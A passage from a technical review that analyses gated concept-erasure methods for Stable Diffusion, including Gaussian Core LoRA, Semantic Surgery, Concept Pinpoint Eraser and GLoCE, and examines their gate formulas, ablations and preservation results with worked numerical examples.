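Lyu and colleagues give the same explanation for this as for Snoopy's middling scores, which is that the character is gone in every version and the scores differ mostly because of the background. This explanation has some merit. ESD scores very well on the error rate, and the group's samples show that it tends to produce nearly empty backgrounds after many erasures. A method that removes only the character will score worse on a measure that favors wiping out the whole scene.

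The explanation doesn't work for the gate, though. The group took "Mickey" from CLIP's own token vocabulary, so every test prompt has a token share of 1 and, by the formula, a gate of 1. Multiplying by 1 changes nothing, so the same adapter with the same seed should give the same picture, including the background, and the same error rate. Yet adding the gate lowered the error rate from 78.88 to 41.12 without anchoring, and from 35.12 to 13.50 with it. Either the software produced a lower gate value than the formula does, or the columns come from adapters that differ in some other way. The simplest reading is that Mickey received a weaker correction.

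Another of the group's experiments adds to the doubt, because it suggests that the ablation may have used an unusually weak Mickey adapter. With adapters for Snoopy and Mickey installed together, Mickey's error rate was 39.50, nearly three times the figure in the ablation. Snoopy's adapter can hardly explain the difference, because on its own it raised Mickey's error rate only from 2.50 to 2.88.

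A direct check would use people or a detector to determine whether the character still appears. The closest test is Xue and colleagues', in which a vision-language model still recognized 36.00% of targets after SPM had erased an object. Because this is far below 86.5% but far above zero, it suggests that the background explains a good part of the remaining CLIP signal and real leakage explains the rest. The comparison is rough because the targets were different.

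Some of the gate's benefit to other concepts may then come from weaker erasure, which an owner could also get by reducing the strength of an ungated adapter. The ablation doesn't include that comparison, so it can't show how much of the benefit comes from weaker erasure.

### The Gaussian support gate

A prompt can request a target like violence in many ways, so the target's name is a poor way to detect such requests. Gaussian Core LoRA, which Gong and colleagues proposed in September 2026, instead uses the region of CLIP's text space that known requests for the target occupy. The gate opens when a prompt falls inside that region.

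To map that region, the method generates 1,000 prompts per target by filling templates with a subject and a phrase, such as "two people" and "in a violent confrontation". The text encoder turns each prompt into token vectors, which the method averages into one vector per prompt. It then subtracts the mean vector of all the target prompts and applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the prompts vary most. It keeps the fewest directions that explain 95% of the variance, which reduces each prompt to a short list of numbers, z.

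A Gaussian mixture model then represents the target prompts as a set of oval clusters. Cluster k has a centre μ_k and a variance for each direction. A statistical criterion that rewards good fit and penalizes extra clusters sets the number of clusters, which is three each for hate and harassment, five for violence, and four for each of the other unsafe categories.

For a new prompt, the gate measures the distance to each centre in units of that cluster's spread:

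d_k(z) = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

This is the square of the Mahalanobis distance. The matrix Σ_k holds the cluster's variances, so d_k is the sum, over directions, of the squared offset divided by the variance. Each cluster also has a support radius τ_k, a cutoff on the same squared scale. It is the value of d_k below which 95% of the cluster's training prompts lie, or 90% for hate and harassment. The gate then takes the smallest ratio and passes it through a sigmoid:

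r(z) = min over k of d_k(z)/τ_k

g(z) = σ((1 − r(z))/0.2)

For example, suppose a cluster is centred at (0, 0) with variances 4 and 1, and the cutoff is 6. A prompt at (2, 1) has d = 4/4 + 1/1 = 2, so r is 0.33 and the gate is 0.97. A prompt at (2, 3) has d = 4/4 + 9/1 = 10, so r is 1.67 and the gate is 0.03.

| Normalized distance r | Position of the prompt | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At a cluster's centre | 0.993 |
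| 1 | On the boundary | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | Slightly outside | 0.27 |
| 2 | Well outside | 0.007 |

The gate falls off more sharply with distance than with r, because r uses squared distances. A prompt at r = 2 is only about 1.4 times as far from the centre as the boundary is, but the gate is already almost shut there. The gate in Facilitated Transport never falls off this steeply.

The Gaussian gate has its own weaknesses. About one training prompt in 20 lies outside its cluster's boundary, or one in 10 for hate and harassment. Unless another cluster covers such a prompt, the gate opens less than halfway, even though the method's developers wrote the prompt as an example of the target. Averaging the tokens also dilutes a short unsafe phrase in a long prompt. Lyu's group had the same problem with the cosine and added the token share to address it, but the Gaussian gate has no similar safeguard.

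The projection could also cause the gate to activate on harmless prompts. It keeps the directions along which the target prompts differ from one another, but the method subtracts their mean, which contains whatever they all have in common. A peaceful prompt about two people might differ from the violent ones mainly in a direction that the projection discards, and it would then fall inside a cluster. Varying the violent phrases in the training prompts should reduce this risk but may not eliminate it. Gong and colleagues could settle this by publishing the gate's values on the harmless counterparts they wrote for training, but they report only the finished images.

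### Why cluster probabilities can't do the gate's job

The cluster probabilities that a mixture model produces for each prompt can't serve as a gate, because they always add up to 1. They indicate which cluster is most likely, assuming the prompt belongs to one of them, so they can't be used to detect a prompt that belongs to none, such as one about soup.

Suppose there are two equally common clusters on a line, centred at 0 and 4, each with variance 1. A harmless prompt lies at 20. Its squared distances to the two centres are 400 and 256, so the model assigns it to the second cluster with a probability of almost exactly 1. A gate based on that probability would open fully. The support gate, with a squared-distance cutoff of 3.84 that covers 95% of each cluster, computes r = 256/3.84 ≈ 67 and stays shut.

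The probabilities have a different use in Gaussian Core LoRA, where they adjust what the adapter does once the gate is open. The change to a weight matrix in layer l is

ΔW_l(z) = g(z) B_l C_l(z) A_l

An ordinary LoRA of rank 8 has eight channels. Each measures one feature of the input with a row of A and adds to the output in the direction set by the matching column of B. The extra matrix C, the paper's "dynamic core", lets the feature measured in one channel affect the output of another. A small network computes C from the cluster probabilities and a learned code for the layer, so the same adapter can correct a prompt about a street fight somewhat differently from one about a battlefield.

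The differences are small by design. The core is the identity matrix, which alone would leave the LoRA unchanged, plus a term whose norm cannot exceed 0.5. An 8 × 8 identity matrix has norm √8, or about 2.83, so the prompt can change the core by at most 18%. That seems to be enough to matter, since in the component tests for violence, unsafe images fell from 15.3% with a standard LoRA to 5.5% with the full core.

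The gate is still the main protection for harmless prompts. For a layer input u, the adapter can shift the layer's output by at most 1.5 · g(z) · ‖A‖ · ‖B‖ · ‖u‖. At a gate value of 0.007, the bound is about 1% of ‖A‖ · ‖B‖ · ‖u‖, and at 0.27 it is about 40%.

### Does the Gaussian gate stay shut on everyday prompts?

Gong and colleagues tested preservation on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. They trained one adapter for each of seven unsafe categories, generated 400 images per setting and averaged the results. Gaussian Core LoRA had an FID of 22.6, compared with 26.5 for the best competing method and 36.8 for ESD. Its CLIP score was 27.4, compared with 26.1 for the best competing method and 28.6 for the unedited model.

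It did less harm than the six methods in the comparison, by its developers' own measurements, but its score fell from 28.6 to 27.4, which means that it changed everyday pictures. A closed gate would have left the score unchanged. The FID also indicates a change. The paper leaves the unedited model's FID blank, which suggests that the FID measures distance from that model's own images, in which case identical images would score 0.

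No published variant removes the gate, so there is no direct ablation of it. The closest substitute is a test on violence that varied the percentile used to set the support radius. A higher percentile gives each cluster a wider region.

| Support percentile | Unsafe images | COCO FID | COCO CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.8% | 21.7 | 27.9 |
| 95% | 5.5% | 23.2 | 27.1 |
| 97.5% | 5.3% | 23.3 | 26.6 |
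| 100% | 5.5% | 24.1 | 25.3 |

Widening the region from 90% to 100% lowered the CLIP score by 2.6 points on captions unrelated to violence and barely changed the share of unsafe images, so the gate is too wide at the upper settings. It may also be too wide at the default 95%, since 90% preserved more and allowed only 1.3 percentage points more unsafe images. An owner who cares mostly about ordinary users could reasonably prefer 90%.

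Another of the group's tests shows that the default gate lets some of the correction through on at least some everyday captions. They varied only the rank of the core's adjustable part, keeping the clusters and the percentile fixed so that the gate's value for each prompt stayed the same. COCO FID rose from 20.9 at rank 2 to 23.2 at rank 6. The core can influence a picture only through an open gate, so FID would not have changed if the gate had been closed for every caption.

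COCO FID also rose with the number of clusters. For violence, it was 21.8 with three clusters, 23.2 with five and 25.1 with seven. One plausible reason is that a prompt can activate the gate by being near any one cluster, so each extra cluster gives harmless prompts another way to activate it.

### Semantic Surgery and an exact zero

*Semantic Surgery* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scores the prompt in a similar way, but it edits the text embedding before denoising begins instead of switching on an adapter. It leaves the model's weights unchanged.

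Let e be the full sequence of token embeddings for the prompt. The method subtracts the embedding of an empty prompt from the embedding of the target's name, which gives a concept direction Δ. It then computes the cosine α between e and Δ and turns it into a presence score:

ρ = σ((α − β)/0.02)

If ρ is at least 0.5, the new embedding is e − ρΔ. Otherwise, the embedding is unchanged. This is the gated form again, with −Δ in place of an adapter's output and a cutoff that can make the gate exactly zero.

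The threshold β is −0.12 for everyday objects, −0.06 for nudity, and close to −0.3 for artists and celebrities. A prompt with a cosine of −0.10 to an object's direction gets ρ = 0.73, so the method removes 73% of the direction. At −0.14, the score is 0.27 and the method removes nothing. Because a difference of 0.04 in the cosine can determine whether the method removes anything, it depends on a clean separation between prompts that contain the target and prompts that don't.

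To test for that separation, Xiong and colleagues generated 300 prompts for each of four concepts: "chair", "nude", "Van Gogh" and "red". A hundred contained the concept, a hundred used a synonym or close variant, and a hundred replaced it with something of the same kind, such as a lamp for a chair. The scores of the replacement prompts overlapped very little with those of the other two sets. However, the method handles template prompts like these best, and the researchers acknowledge that abstract or metaphorical concepts, such as a feeling of nostalgia, may not have a clean direction.

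After the method erased 100 artistic styles from Stable Diffusion v1.4, the model had an FID of 14.04 and a CLIP score of 31.34 on 30,000 COCO captions. Both figures match the unedited model's to the second decimal, as expected if the cutoff kept the gate shut on practically every caption. MACE, which changes the weights, had a CLIP score of 29.51 in the same test.

Semantic Surgery doesn't always do this well. With 100 celebrities erased, its FID rose from about 14.06 to 14.45, presumably because it edited some captions. With nudity erased, its CLIP score fell to 30.75.

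The comparison with Gaussian Core LoRA is not controlled, because the two groups used different model versions, targets and numbers of images. It does show that a score computed from the prompt alone can leave ordinary captions untouched, even with 100 targets, when low values count as zero. Neither Facilitated Transport nor the Gaussian gate has such a cutoff, but an owner could add one with a single line of code that sets every gate value below 0.1 to zero. That would help wherever the damage comes from many slightly open gates, but not for captions on which the gate opens wide.

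With a cutoff, some requests for the target can also go uncorrected because they score just below it. Xiong and colleagues measured this by varying the minimum presence score needed to trigger the edit. They tested 10 kinds of object, using paraphrases such as "a sleek jetliner soaring through clear skies" for an airplane.

| Minimum presence score | Equivalent cosine | Target still drawn from paraphrases | Other objects drawn correctly |
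|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −0.06 | 24.2% | 88.40% |
| 0.5 (default) | −0.12 | 6.4% | 87.38% |
| 0.05 | −0.18 | 3.5% | 84.90% |

The group describes performance as stable between 0.05 and 0.5, which is fair for its combined score, but at 0.95 leakage is almost four times the default figure. The unedited model draws the other objects correctly in 87.33% of cases, so the default has essentially no effect on their accuracy, while the lowest setting reduces it by about two and a half points. Because the sigmoid is so steep, moving from 0.95 to 0.05 corresponds to a shift of only 0.12 in the cosine. An owner adding a new target would need example prompts to set the threshold that precisely.

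No threshold helps when the prompt contains no trace of the target. With "tree" as the target, Xiong and colleagues entered the prompt "a road". The presence score was low, so the method left the prompt unedited, and the model drew trees because it has learned that roads tend to have trees beside them. They therefore run a detector on the finished image and, if it finds the target, generate the image again with a stronger edit. On the I2P prompts, this second pass reduced nudity detections from 47 to 1. But the detector's mistakes can cause unnecessary edits. With "automobile" as the target, it sometimes mistook a truck for a car and triggered an edit on a prompt that the first pass had correctly left unedited.

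## Gates learned on the tokens of the prompt

A gate that reduces the prompt to one score has trouble distinguishing names that share a word. When Tom Cruise is the target, Facilitated Transport opens at least halfway for any prompt about Tom Hanks. Lee and colleagues at Seoul National University published Concept Pinpoint Eraser (CPE) in 2025. It gives each token its own gate value and learns how that value should depend on the other tokens. Gong and colleagues' later gate averages the tokens before scoring them, so it can't treat tokens in the same prompt differently.

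CPE's design follows from a theorem about edits that have no gate.

### Why a fixed edit disturbs other concepts

Many erasure methods add a fixed ΔW to the matrices that compute keys and values, which shifts the keys or values of a prompt with token embeddings E by ΔW·E. Lee and colleagues prove that the change in the cross-attention layer's output can't exceed a weighted sum of the sizes of these shifts. An edit therefore needs a large shift on the target to change the output much there, and keeping the shift small on every other prompt guarantees that the layer's output for those prompts stays close to the original.

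The theorem gives the average shift on other prompts. It assumes that the embeddings of non-target concepts form a Gaussian mixture. Cluster r occurs with probability π_r and has mean embeddings M_r, and each token varies around its mean with the same variance σ_r² in every direction. Then

expected ‖ΔW·E‖² = C‖ΔW‖² + Σ_r π_r‖ΔW·M_r‖²

where C = m Σ_r π_r σ_r², m is the number of tokens, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. (The paper's main text leaves out the factor m, but its proof includes it.) A carefully chosen edit can make the second term zero by ignoring every cluster's mean. The first term depends only on the size of the edit and on how widely the embeddings scatter, so it is zero only if there is no edit or no scatter.

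Suppose each token has two components and the edit's ΔW maps (a, b) to (−2a, 0). The edit then shifts a target token at (1, 0) by 2, and ‖ΔW‖² is 4. Suppose also that the non-target tokens form one cluster with variance 0.25 in each direction.

| Edit | Shift of the target | Expected squared disturbance, cluster centred at (0, 3) | The same, cluster centred at (0.5, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original strength | 2 | 1 | 2 |
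| Double strength | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Double strength, gate at 0.1 for non-target tokens | 4 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Double strength, ideal gate | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the strength of a fixed edit quadruples the expected squared disturbance, so the typical disturbance, its square root, doubles. Because the shift of the target also doubles, changing the strength doesn't make the edit more selective.

The last row shows the paper's result for an ideal gate, which is 1 for embeddings of the target and 0 for all others. With such a gate, the expected disturbance of non-target concepts is zero however large ΔW is. This is true almost by definition, and the group concedes that nobody can build a perfect gate. A more useful corollary covers imperfect gates. If the gate has the same value g for every token of a non-target cluster, that cluster's contribution to the expected squared disturbance is multiplied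 by g², so a gate value of 0.1 removes 99% of it. A real gate's value, however, varies within each cluster.

### How far the theorem reaches

The most important assumption is that variance is equal in every direction. If the non-target tokens in the example varied only in their second component, the first term would disappear, because the edit acts only on the first component. A fixed edit could then erase the target and leave a cluster centred at (0, 3) unchanged. This may be partly possible with real embeddings. *Erasing Thousands of Concepts* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same laboratory, reports that the embeddings of a single concept, collected from thousands of sentences, vary along very few directions. However, the embeddings of all non-target concepts together presumably vary along many more.

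SPEED, the weight edit by Li and colleagues, tries to confine the change to directions that are barely present in the embeddings of the concepts to be kept. Seo and colleagues compared it with CPE after each had erased 50 celebrities. A face-recognition program still identified 73.82% of the images of other celebrities under SPEED and 88.26% under CPE. The results for artistic styles were much closer, with kernel inception distances (multiplied by 100, as in all the figures below) of 0.07 for SPEED and 0.01 for CPE. A fixed edit seems to preserve distant concepts fairly well but close ones less well, because their embeddings lie in much the same directions as the target's. However, the laboratory that developed CPE ran the comparison, and SPEED's developers might have tuned SPEED better.

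The Gaussian shape is also doubtful. Seo's group found that concept embeddings have heavy tails, meaning that unusual values are more common than a Gaussian predicts, and fitted them with mixtures of Student's t-distributions instead. After their erasure method had removed 50 celebrities, the program recognized them in 0.24% of images when the method used t-distributions and in 8.96% when it used Gaussians. If anything, heavy tails increase the average disturbance from fixed edits, since a few unusual embeddings can shift a long way, but they also make that average a poor guide to what happens to a typical prompt.

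The theorem also covers only the shift in keys and values inside cross-attention. The bound that links this shift to the layer's output is an upper limit, so a large shift can be harmless. For instance, if an edit adds the same vector to every token's key, the softmax cancels the change and the attention weights stay the same. Lee and colleagues assume that a change in the layer's output changes the image. Their theorem gives a good reason to try a gate, but only experiments can show whether images of other concepts get visibly worse without one.

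### The Residual Attention Gate

CPE attaches a module called a Residual Attention Gate to the key and value matrices of each cross-attention layer. For each target concept, the module does three things with the prompt's token embeddings e₁, …, e_m.

It first lets the tokens attend to one another. Two thin matrices, U₁ and U₂, play the part of queries and keys:

A = softmax((U₁E)ᵀ(U₂E)/√m)

Column i of A holds token i's weights over all the tokens in the prompt, and these weights sum to 1. The module uses them to compute a weighted average ē_i, which describes token i in its context. This step is separate from the model's own cross-attention, which links tokens to positions in the image.

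Next, it computes a gate value for each token with a learned vector v:

g_i = σ(v · ē_i)

Finally, it adds a low-rank correction, scaled by that value, to the original key or value:

new output for token i = W e_i + g_i U₄ᵀU₃ ē_i

The correction acts on the averaged vector ē_i rather than on the token's own embedding, so the context affects both how strongly the module acts and what it adds.

All layers share U₁, U₂ and v, because whether a prompt names Bill Clinton doesn't depend on the layer. U₃ and U₄ are specific to each key or value matrix. For a celebrity, U₁ and U₂ have rank 16 and the correction has rank one. The module has about 75,000 parameters per celebrity, roughly a third of them in the gate, compared with about 430,000 for an SPM adapter. The gate values depend only on the text, so they stay the same through all denoising steps.

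### Bill Clinton and Bill Murray

Lee and colleagues use two people who share a first name to explain why the gate needs attention between tokens. If Bill Clinton is the target, the gate should open for his name and stay shut for Bill Murray's, although both contain the token "Bill". *MACE* (2024) had already used the same pair in its sample images to check that erasing one man did not affect images of the other.

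CLIP's text encoder processes a prompt from left to right, so each token's embedding depends only on that token and the ones before it. "Bill" therefore has the same embedding in "a portrait of Bill Clinton" and "a portrait of Bill Murray", and a gate that scored each embedding separately would have to give it the same value in both prompts. The gate can distinguish the two only if it also uses the next token.

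As an example with invented numbers, suppose v gives a score of 0 to "Bill", 6 to "Clinton" and −6 to "Murray", leaving aside the other tokens.

| Token | Weight on "Bill" | Weight on the surname | Score after averaging | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bill" in "Bill Clinton" | 0.3 | 0.7 | 4.2 | 0.985 |
| "Clinton" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 0.996 |
| "Bill" in "Bill Murray" | 0.3 | 0.7 | −4.2 | 0.015 |
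| "Murray" | 0.1 | 0.9 | −5.4 | 0.004 |

Without the averaging, "Bill" would have a score of 0 and a gate of 0.5 in both prompts. Bill Murray's first name would then get half of the correction, and Bill Clinton's would get only half of what it should.

Because of the left-to-right order, every token after "Clinton" can also carry some information about him, including the padding that fills the rest of the 77 positions. A gate that opened only on the two words of the name could therefore leave part of the concept in place. CPE's gate has a value for every position, so it can open on later tokens too, but it may then act on words unrelated to the name.

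The paper gives no gate values or separate results for the two Bills, but its lists of names allow a rough check. In the main experiment, the group erased 50 celebrities and tested whether the model could still draw 100 others. Twelve of those 100 share a first name with someone erased, including Bill Murray and Bill Nye, three Amys, and Emma Roberts. The program recognized the celebrity in 90.86% of the original model's images of the 100, and in 88.26% after erasure. Even if the entire loss of 2.6 points came from images of those twelve, about three-quarters of their recognizable images would have survived. Evidently, a shared first name doesn't usually activate the gate.

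### Training the gate to open and to close

Lee's group trains one module per target with two losses. The erasing loss uses the same idea as those of ESD and SPM, but applies it to keys and values instead of predicted noise. With surrogate embeddings E_sur and target embeddings E_tar, the goal for the corrected output is

W E_sur − ηW(E_tar − E_sur)

and the loss is the squared distance from it. For celebrities the surrogate is "a person" and η is 0.3, so the goal lies slightly beyond the surrogate, on the side away from the target.

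Because the loss uses only token embeddings and a few matrices, training does not require running the full diffusion model. Training for one celebrity takes about two minutes on an A6000 graphics card, or seven with the adversarial training described below.

The attention anchoring loss teaches the module to do nothing on anchor concepts. It is simply the average size of the module's output on their embeddings:

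L_att = average of ‖R(E_anc)‖

where R is the gated correction. Training can reduce this loss by closing the gate or by making the low-rank correction small on the anchors, and the loss doesn't favour either. The group weights it by a factor of 100,000 for celebrities. It also calculates from the original model's weights how much a change in keys or values could affect each layer. Changes to keys count for much more than changes to values.

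Lee's group chose anchors close to the target, whereas SPM's latent anchoring mostly samples distant ones. For celebrities, they asked ChatGPT for 500 famous names, picked the 50 whose embeddings were most similar to the target's, and added 100 expressions that mean roughly "celebrities". The anchors for Hugh Jackman include Tom Cruise, Keanu Reeves and Hugh Grant. Some, such as Chris Evans, are also on the list of people to erase. This causes no conflict because a separate module erases Chris Evans, and Hugh Jackman's module only has to leave him unchanged.

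The choice of anchors made a considerable difference:

| Anchors | Erased celebrities recognized | Other celebrities recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Similar celebrities and similar expressions | 0.37% | 88.26% |
| Similar celebrities only | 0.63% | 87.75% |
| Similar expressions only | 0.31% | 83.54% |
| Everyday captions from COCO | 0.26% | 81.56% |

Everyday captions did little to protect other celebrities, as one would expect if the gate has to learn its boundary from names near it.

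A list of 150 phrases is still short, so a module could learn to ignore only those phrases. To prevent this, training adds a little random noise to the embeddings of two anchors and then mixes them, Ẽ = ζẼ₁ + (1 − ζ)Ẽ₂, with ζ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Noise and mixing together raised the recognition rate for other celebrities from 86.73% to 88.26% without weakening the erasure. Ten times as much noise did weaken it, and the program recognized erased celebrities in 23.56% of images, presumably because the anchors had spread so far that they protected the targets too. Raising the weight on the anchoring loss to 100 times its default had a similar effect, with a recognition rate of 34.74% for erased celebrities.

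The preservation figures for celebrities probably overstate slightly how well the gate generalizes. Eight of the people listed as anchors for Hugh Jackman, including Keanu Reeves and Jason Statham, are also among the 100 in the preservation test, so the gate was tested on some of the names it was trained on. The results for artistic styles don't have this problem, since the anchors in the celebrity experiment contained no styles.

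A prepared list of anchors may not be necessary. Seo and colleagues replaced it with embeddings sampled from the outer edge of each target's own distribution, plus random noise. With their method, other celebrities remained recognizable in 89.37% of images and the erased ones in 0.24%. The method uses a larger module that works differently from CPE's, so CPE may still need its list, but hand-picked neighbours seem less essential than the comparison above suggests.

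### Training against embeddings that restore the concept

A gate that opens only on the examples it was trained on may miss other ways of asking for the target. Lee and colleagues therefore alternate between attack and defence. After a first round of ordinary training, they freeze the module and learn small vectors that, when added to the target's embeddings, make the corrected layer produce the target's original keys and values. They then freeze these vectors and train the module to erase the altered embeddings along with the ordinary ones. For celebrities, they learn 16 vectors at a time over five stages.

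Because the learned vectors don't have to correspond to any words, training can cover parts of the embedding space that no list of paraphrases would reach, but some of it goes toward inputs that no user could type. The anchoring loss is applied throughout, which makes the module less likely to counter the learned vectors by opening the gate for every prompt.

### What each part of CPE contributes

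The group tested the parts by removing them one at a time in the experiment with 50 celebrities. The last column measures how far images in 100 artistic styles moved from the original model's.

| Version | Erased celebrities recognized | Other celebrities recognized | Artistic styles, kernel inception distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.35% | 90.86% | – |
| Full CPE | 0.37% | 88.26% | 0.01 |
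| Without the gate | 9.83% | 83.96% | 1.83 |
| Without the anchoring loss | 0.07% | 72.54% | 0.12 |
| Without adversarial training | 2.23% | 88.31% | 0.01 |

The erasure test used 1,250 images, so 0.37% is about five images and 2.23% is about 28. Small differences in the first column, such as 0.37% versus 0.07%, represent a few images.

Adversarial training removed most of the remaining leakage and had almost no effect on images of other celebrities. It helps even with ordinary prompts, such as "a portrait of" followed by the name. In a separate test on nudity prompts, an optimized attack succeeded about as often with the gate as without it until the group added this training, so the gate alone offers little protection against a determined attacker.

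The version without the gate keeps the low-rank correction and trains it with the same erasing loss, anchoring loss and adversarial procedure, so the losses can't explain the difference between it and the full method. With the gate, the program recognized far fewer erased celebrities and 4.3 percentage points more of the others. This fits the theorem, which suggests that an ungated correction would do worse at both tasks. The anchoring loss penalizes a fixed correction for anything it does to similar names, which leaves the correction too weak on the target and still too strong elsewhere.

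The gate and the anchoring loss protect different things. Removing the anchoring loss lowered the score for other celebrities by 15.7 points, nearly four times the drop from removing the gate, so the loss provides most of the protection for people similar to the target. Artistic styles depended far more on the gate. Their distance from the original rose to 1.83 without the gate, but only to 0.12 without the anchoring loss. The gate therefore seems to generalize to concepts outside its training data. It stays nearly shut for style prompts, which look nothing like a celebrity's name, even though no anchor trained it to do so.

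Results from two simpler gates, which the group describes only briefly, support the same conclusion. The simplest kept other celebrities recognizable in 84.34% of images, hardly better than no gate, but reduced the distance for styles to 0.19. If, as seems likely, this version lacked attention between tokens, then a crude gate is enough to spare unrelated concepts, and the attention is what helps with similar names. The attention doesn't need much capacity, since cutting U₁ and U₂ from rank 16 to rank one lowered the rate for other celebrities only to 87.63%.

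Some of the improvement could come from the parameters the gate adds, though probably only a small part. Raising the rank of the correction from 1 to 16 in the full method brought no clear gain, although the group didn't repeat that test without the gate. A bigger complication is that 50 modules were running together. For each token, CPE applies only the module with the highest gate value. Without gates, there are no values to compare, so all 50 corrections presumably add up on every token. Some of the damage to artistic styles may come from that sum, in which case the gate would help much less when an owner erases only one person.

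### Attentional Concept Erasure uses a fixed edit

Carter (2025), in *ACE*, also describes "gating" in cross-attention, under the name Attentional Concept Erasure. (Another method with the same acronym, Anti-Editing Concept Erasure, is unrelated. *ACE* in that sense aims to stop users from adding an erased concept by editing an image.) Carter's method changes the keys and values of the tokens that name the target:

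new key of token j = K_j ⊙ (1 − m_j g)

Here ⊙ multiplies component by component. The mask m_j is 1 if token j belongs to the concept and 0 otherwise, and the vector g sets how much of each component to remove. If g is (1, 0.2), a concept token's key of (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0, 0.4). Carter first estimates g with a formula and then refines it by training.

After that, g is the same for every prompt. The prompt affects only the mask, which marks where the concept's tokens occur. Unlike CPE, the method doesn't compute a strength from the context. It is therefore a fixed edit applied at certain positions rather than a gate in the sense used for the other methods here. With Bill Clinton as the target, the mask would either mark "Bill" in every prompt, which would also affect prompts for Bill Murray, or need an extra rule for matching whole names, which Carter doesn't provide.

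The mask also makes it harder to erase a concept that the prompt describes without naming. A prompt for "a red vehicle with four wheels" doesn't contain the word "car", so if the mask covers only the concept's own tokens, g has no effect on the image. Carter adds such descriptions to the training prompts. It reports that after the method had erased 100 celebrities, a face-recognition program identified 1.2% of them, compared with 8% without the descriptions and 15% with the formula alone. But training also changes some of the U-Net's normalization settings, which have no mask and affect every prompt. Any improvement on descriptions that contain no marked token would have to come from parameters like these, so it could carry the same risk to other concepts as an ordinary weight edit. The size of that risk is unknown, because Carter gives no recognition rate for the celebrities the model should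 keep, and the results table that the text cites is missing from the paper.

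## Gates that read image features during generation

A gate that reads only the prompt must predict from the words what the model will draw, and the prediction can be wrong. Facilitated Transport's gate opened for "Mickey" when the original model drew no Mickey, and Semantic Surgery failed to detect the trees drawn beside "a road". A gate that reads image features during generation could in principle get both cases right, and could also treat parts of the picture differently. But image features are harder to interpret than words because they also encode pose, lighting and background.

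GLoCE, from the same laboratory as CPE, computes a gate value at every position in a layer. It needs no gradient training because all its parameters come from statistics of a few generated images.

### How GLoCE replaces the target's features

A layer outputs a grid of positions with a feature vector at each one. In the example layer that Lee and colleagues examined, each vector has 640 components. The vectors for any one concept vary mainly along a few directions, so a few thin matrices can describe them.

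To erase a celebrity, the method first chooses mapping concepts, which are the surrogates that will replace the target. It then does the following:

1. It generates three images of the target and three of each mapping concept, and records the feature vectors at every position during denoising steps 10 to 20.
2. It averages the vectors, which gives a mean μ_tar for the target and μ_map for the mapping concepts.
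3. It runs principal component analysis on each set. It keeps 16 directions for the target, as the columns of V_tar, and two for the mapping concepts, as the columns of V_map.

The replacement for a feature vector X is then

X′ = η[μ_map + V_map V_mapᵀ(I − V_tar V_tarᵀ)(X − μ_tar)]

The formula subtracts the target's mean, then removes what remains along the target's main directions, keeps only the part along the mapping concepts' two directions, and adds the mapping mean. The strength η is 1 for celebrities.

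Suppose features have only three components. The target has mean (4, 0, 0) and varies mainly along the first component, while the mapping concept has mean (0, 1, 2) and varies mainly along the second. For X = (5, 1, 3), subtracting the target's mean leaves (1, 1, 3). Removing the first component gives (0, 1, 3), keeping only the second gives (0, 1, 0), and adding the mapping mean gives (0, 2, 2). This removes the target's component, but it also replaces the original 3 in the last component, which had nothing to do with the target, with the mapping mean's 2.

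This edit removes all variation between positions except along two directions. Much of the erasure seems to come from moving features to the mapping concepts' average. With 50 celebrities erased, a face-recognition program still identified 1.17% of them. Dropping the constant part of the formula raised that to 6.67%, while dropping V_tar raised it only to 2.17% and dropping V_map only to 3.00%.

The choice of mapping concept affects how well erasure works. The usual surrogate, "a person", left 9.67% of the targets recognizable. Lee and colleagues instead used the three celebrities least similar to the target from a list of 500 names written by ChatGPT. A single dissimilar celebrity worked slightly better than three, leaving 0.83% recognizable, but the model might then draw that person. Averaging three makes this less likely, although the new face still derives from real people unrelated to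 the request.

### The gate and its calibration

At each position, the share of X′ in the blended output is the gate value

s(X) = σ(α(‖Vᵀ(X − β)‖² − γ))

The gate s computes the squared distance of a feature vector from a baseline β along the directions in V and compares it with a centre γ. The slope α sets how abruptly the gate opens.

| Parameter | Role | How GLoCE sets it for a celebrity |
|---|---|---|
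| β | Baseline | Mean feature vector of images of "a celebrity" |
| V | Direction that sets the target apart from the baseline | First principal component of the target's features after subtracting β |
| γ | Score at which the gate is half open | Average peak score in images of similar celebrities, plus 2.5 times the variance of those peaks |
| α | Slope | Steep enough for the gate to reach 0.99 at 0.0025 above γ |

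(Lee's group calls the baseline concept the surrogate, although it plays no part in what replaces the target.)

The baseline removes what the target shares with other famous people. George Clooney's features have a lot in common with Morgan Freeman's, and a gate built on those common features would open for both. Replacing "a celebrity" with an empty prompt reduced recognition of the people the model should keep from 95.17% to 87.83%. Replacing it with "a person" reduced recognition to 93.83%.

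The centre depends on anchor concepts, the three celebrities whose names are most similar to the target's. For each anchor image, the method takes the highest score at any position, because a single open position could be enough to alter a face. Using the variance here is odd because, unlike the standard deviation, it isn't in the same units as the score, so the same factor of 2.5 gives different safety margins in layers whose features differ in scale.

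The calibration rule gives a slope of α = ln(0.99/0.01)/0.0025, or about 1,840, so the gate falls to around 0.00000001 at 0.01 below the centre. In practice, a GLoCE gate is a switch, unlike the gradual prompt gates of SPM and Gaussian Core LoRA. The steepness helps both preservation and erasure. When Lee's group made the transition 100 times wider, recognition of the people to be kept fell to 90.67%, and recognition of the erased people rose to 2.33%.

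As an example with invented numbers, suppose β = (1, 1) and V is the single direction (0.8, 0.6). If the peak scores in three anchor images are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, their mean is 1.2 and their variance is about 0.027, so γ is about 1.27.

| Position | X | Distance along V | Score | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's face | (3, 2) | 2.2 | 4.84 | 1 |
| Another person's face | (1.5, 0.6) | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0 |
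| Background | (0, 1.5) | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Unusual object | (−1, 0) | −2.2 | 4.84 | 1 |

The last row shows a weakness in the formula. Squaring discards the sign, so a feature far from the baseline in the direction opposite to the target's opens the gate as wide as one equally far in the target's direction. The anchors protect against this only if they produce such features, and three celebrity anchors may never do so.

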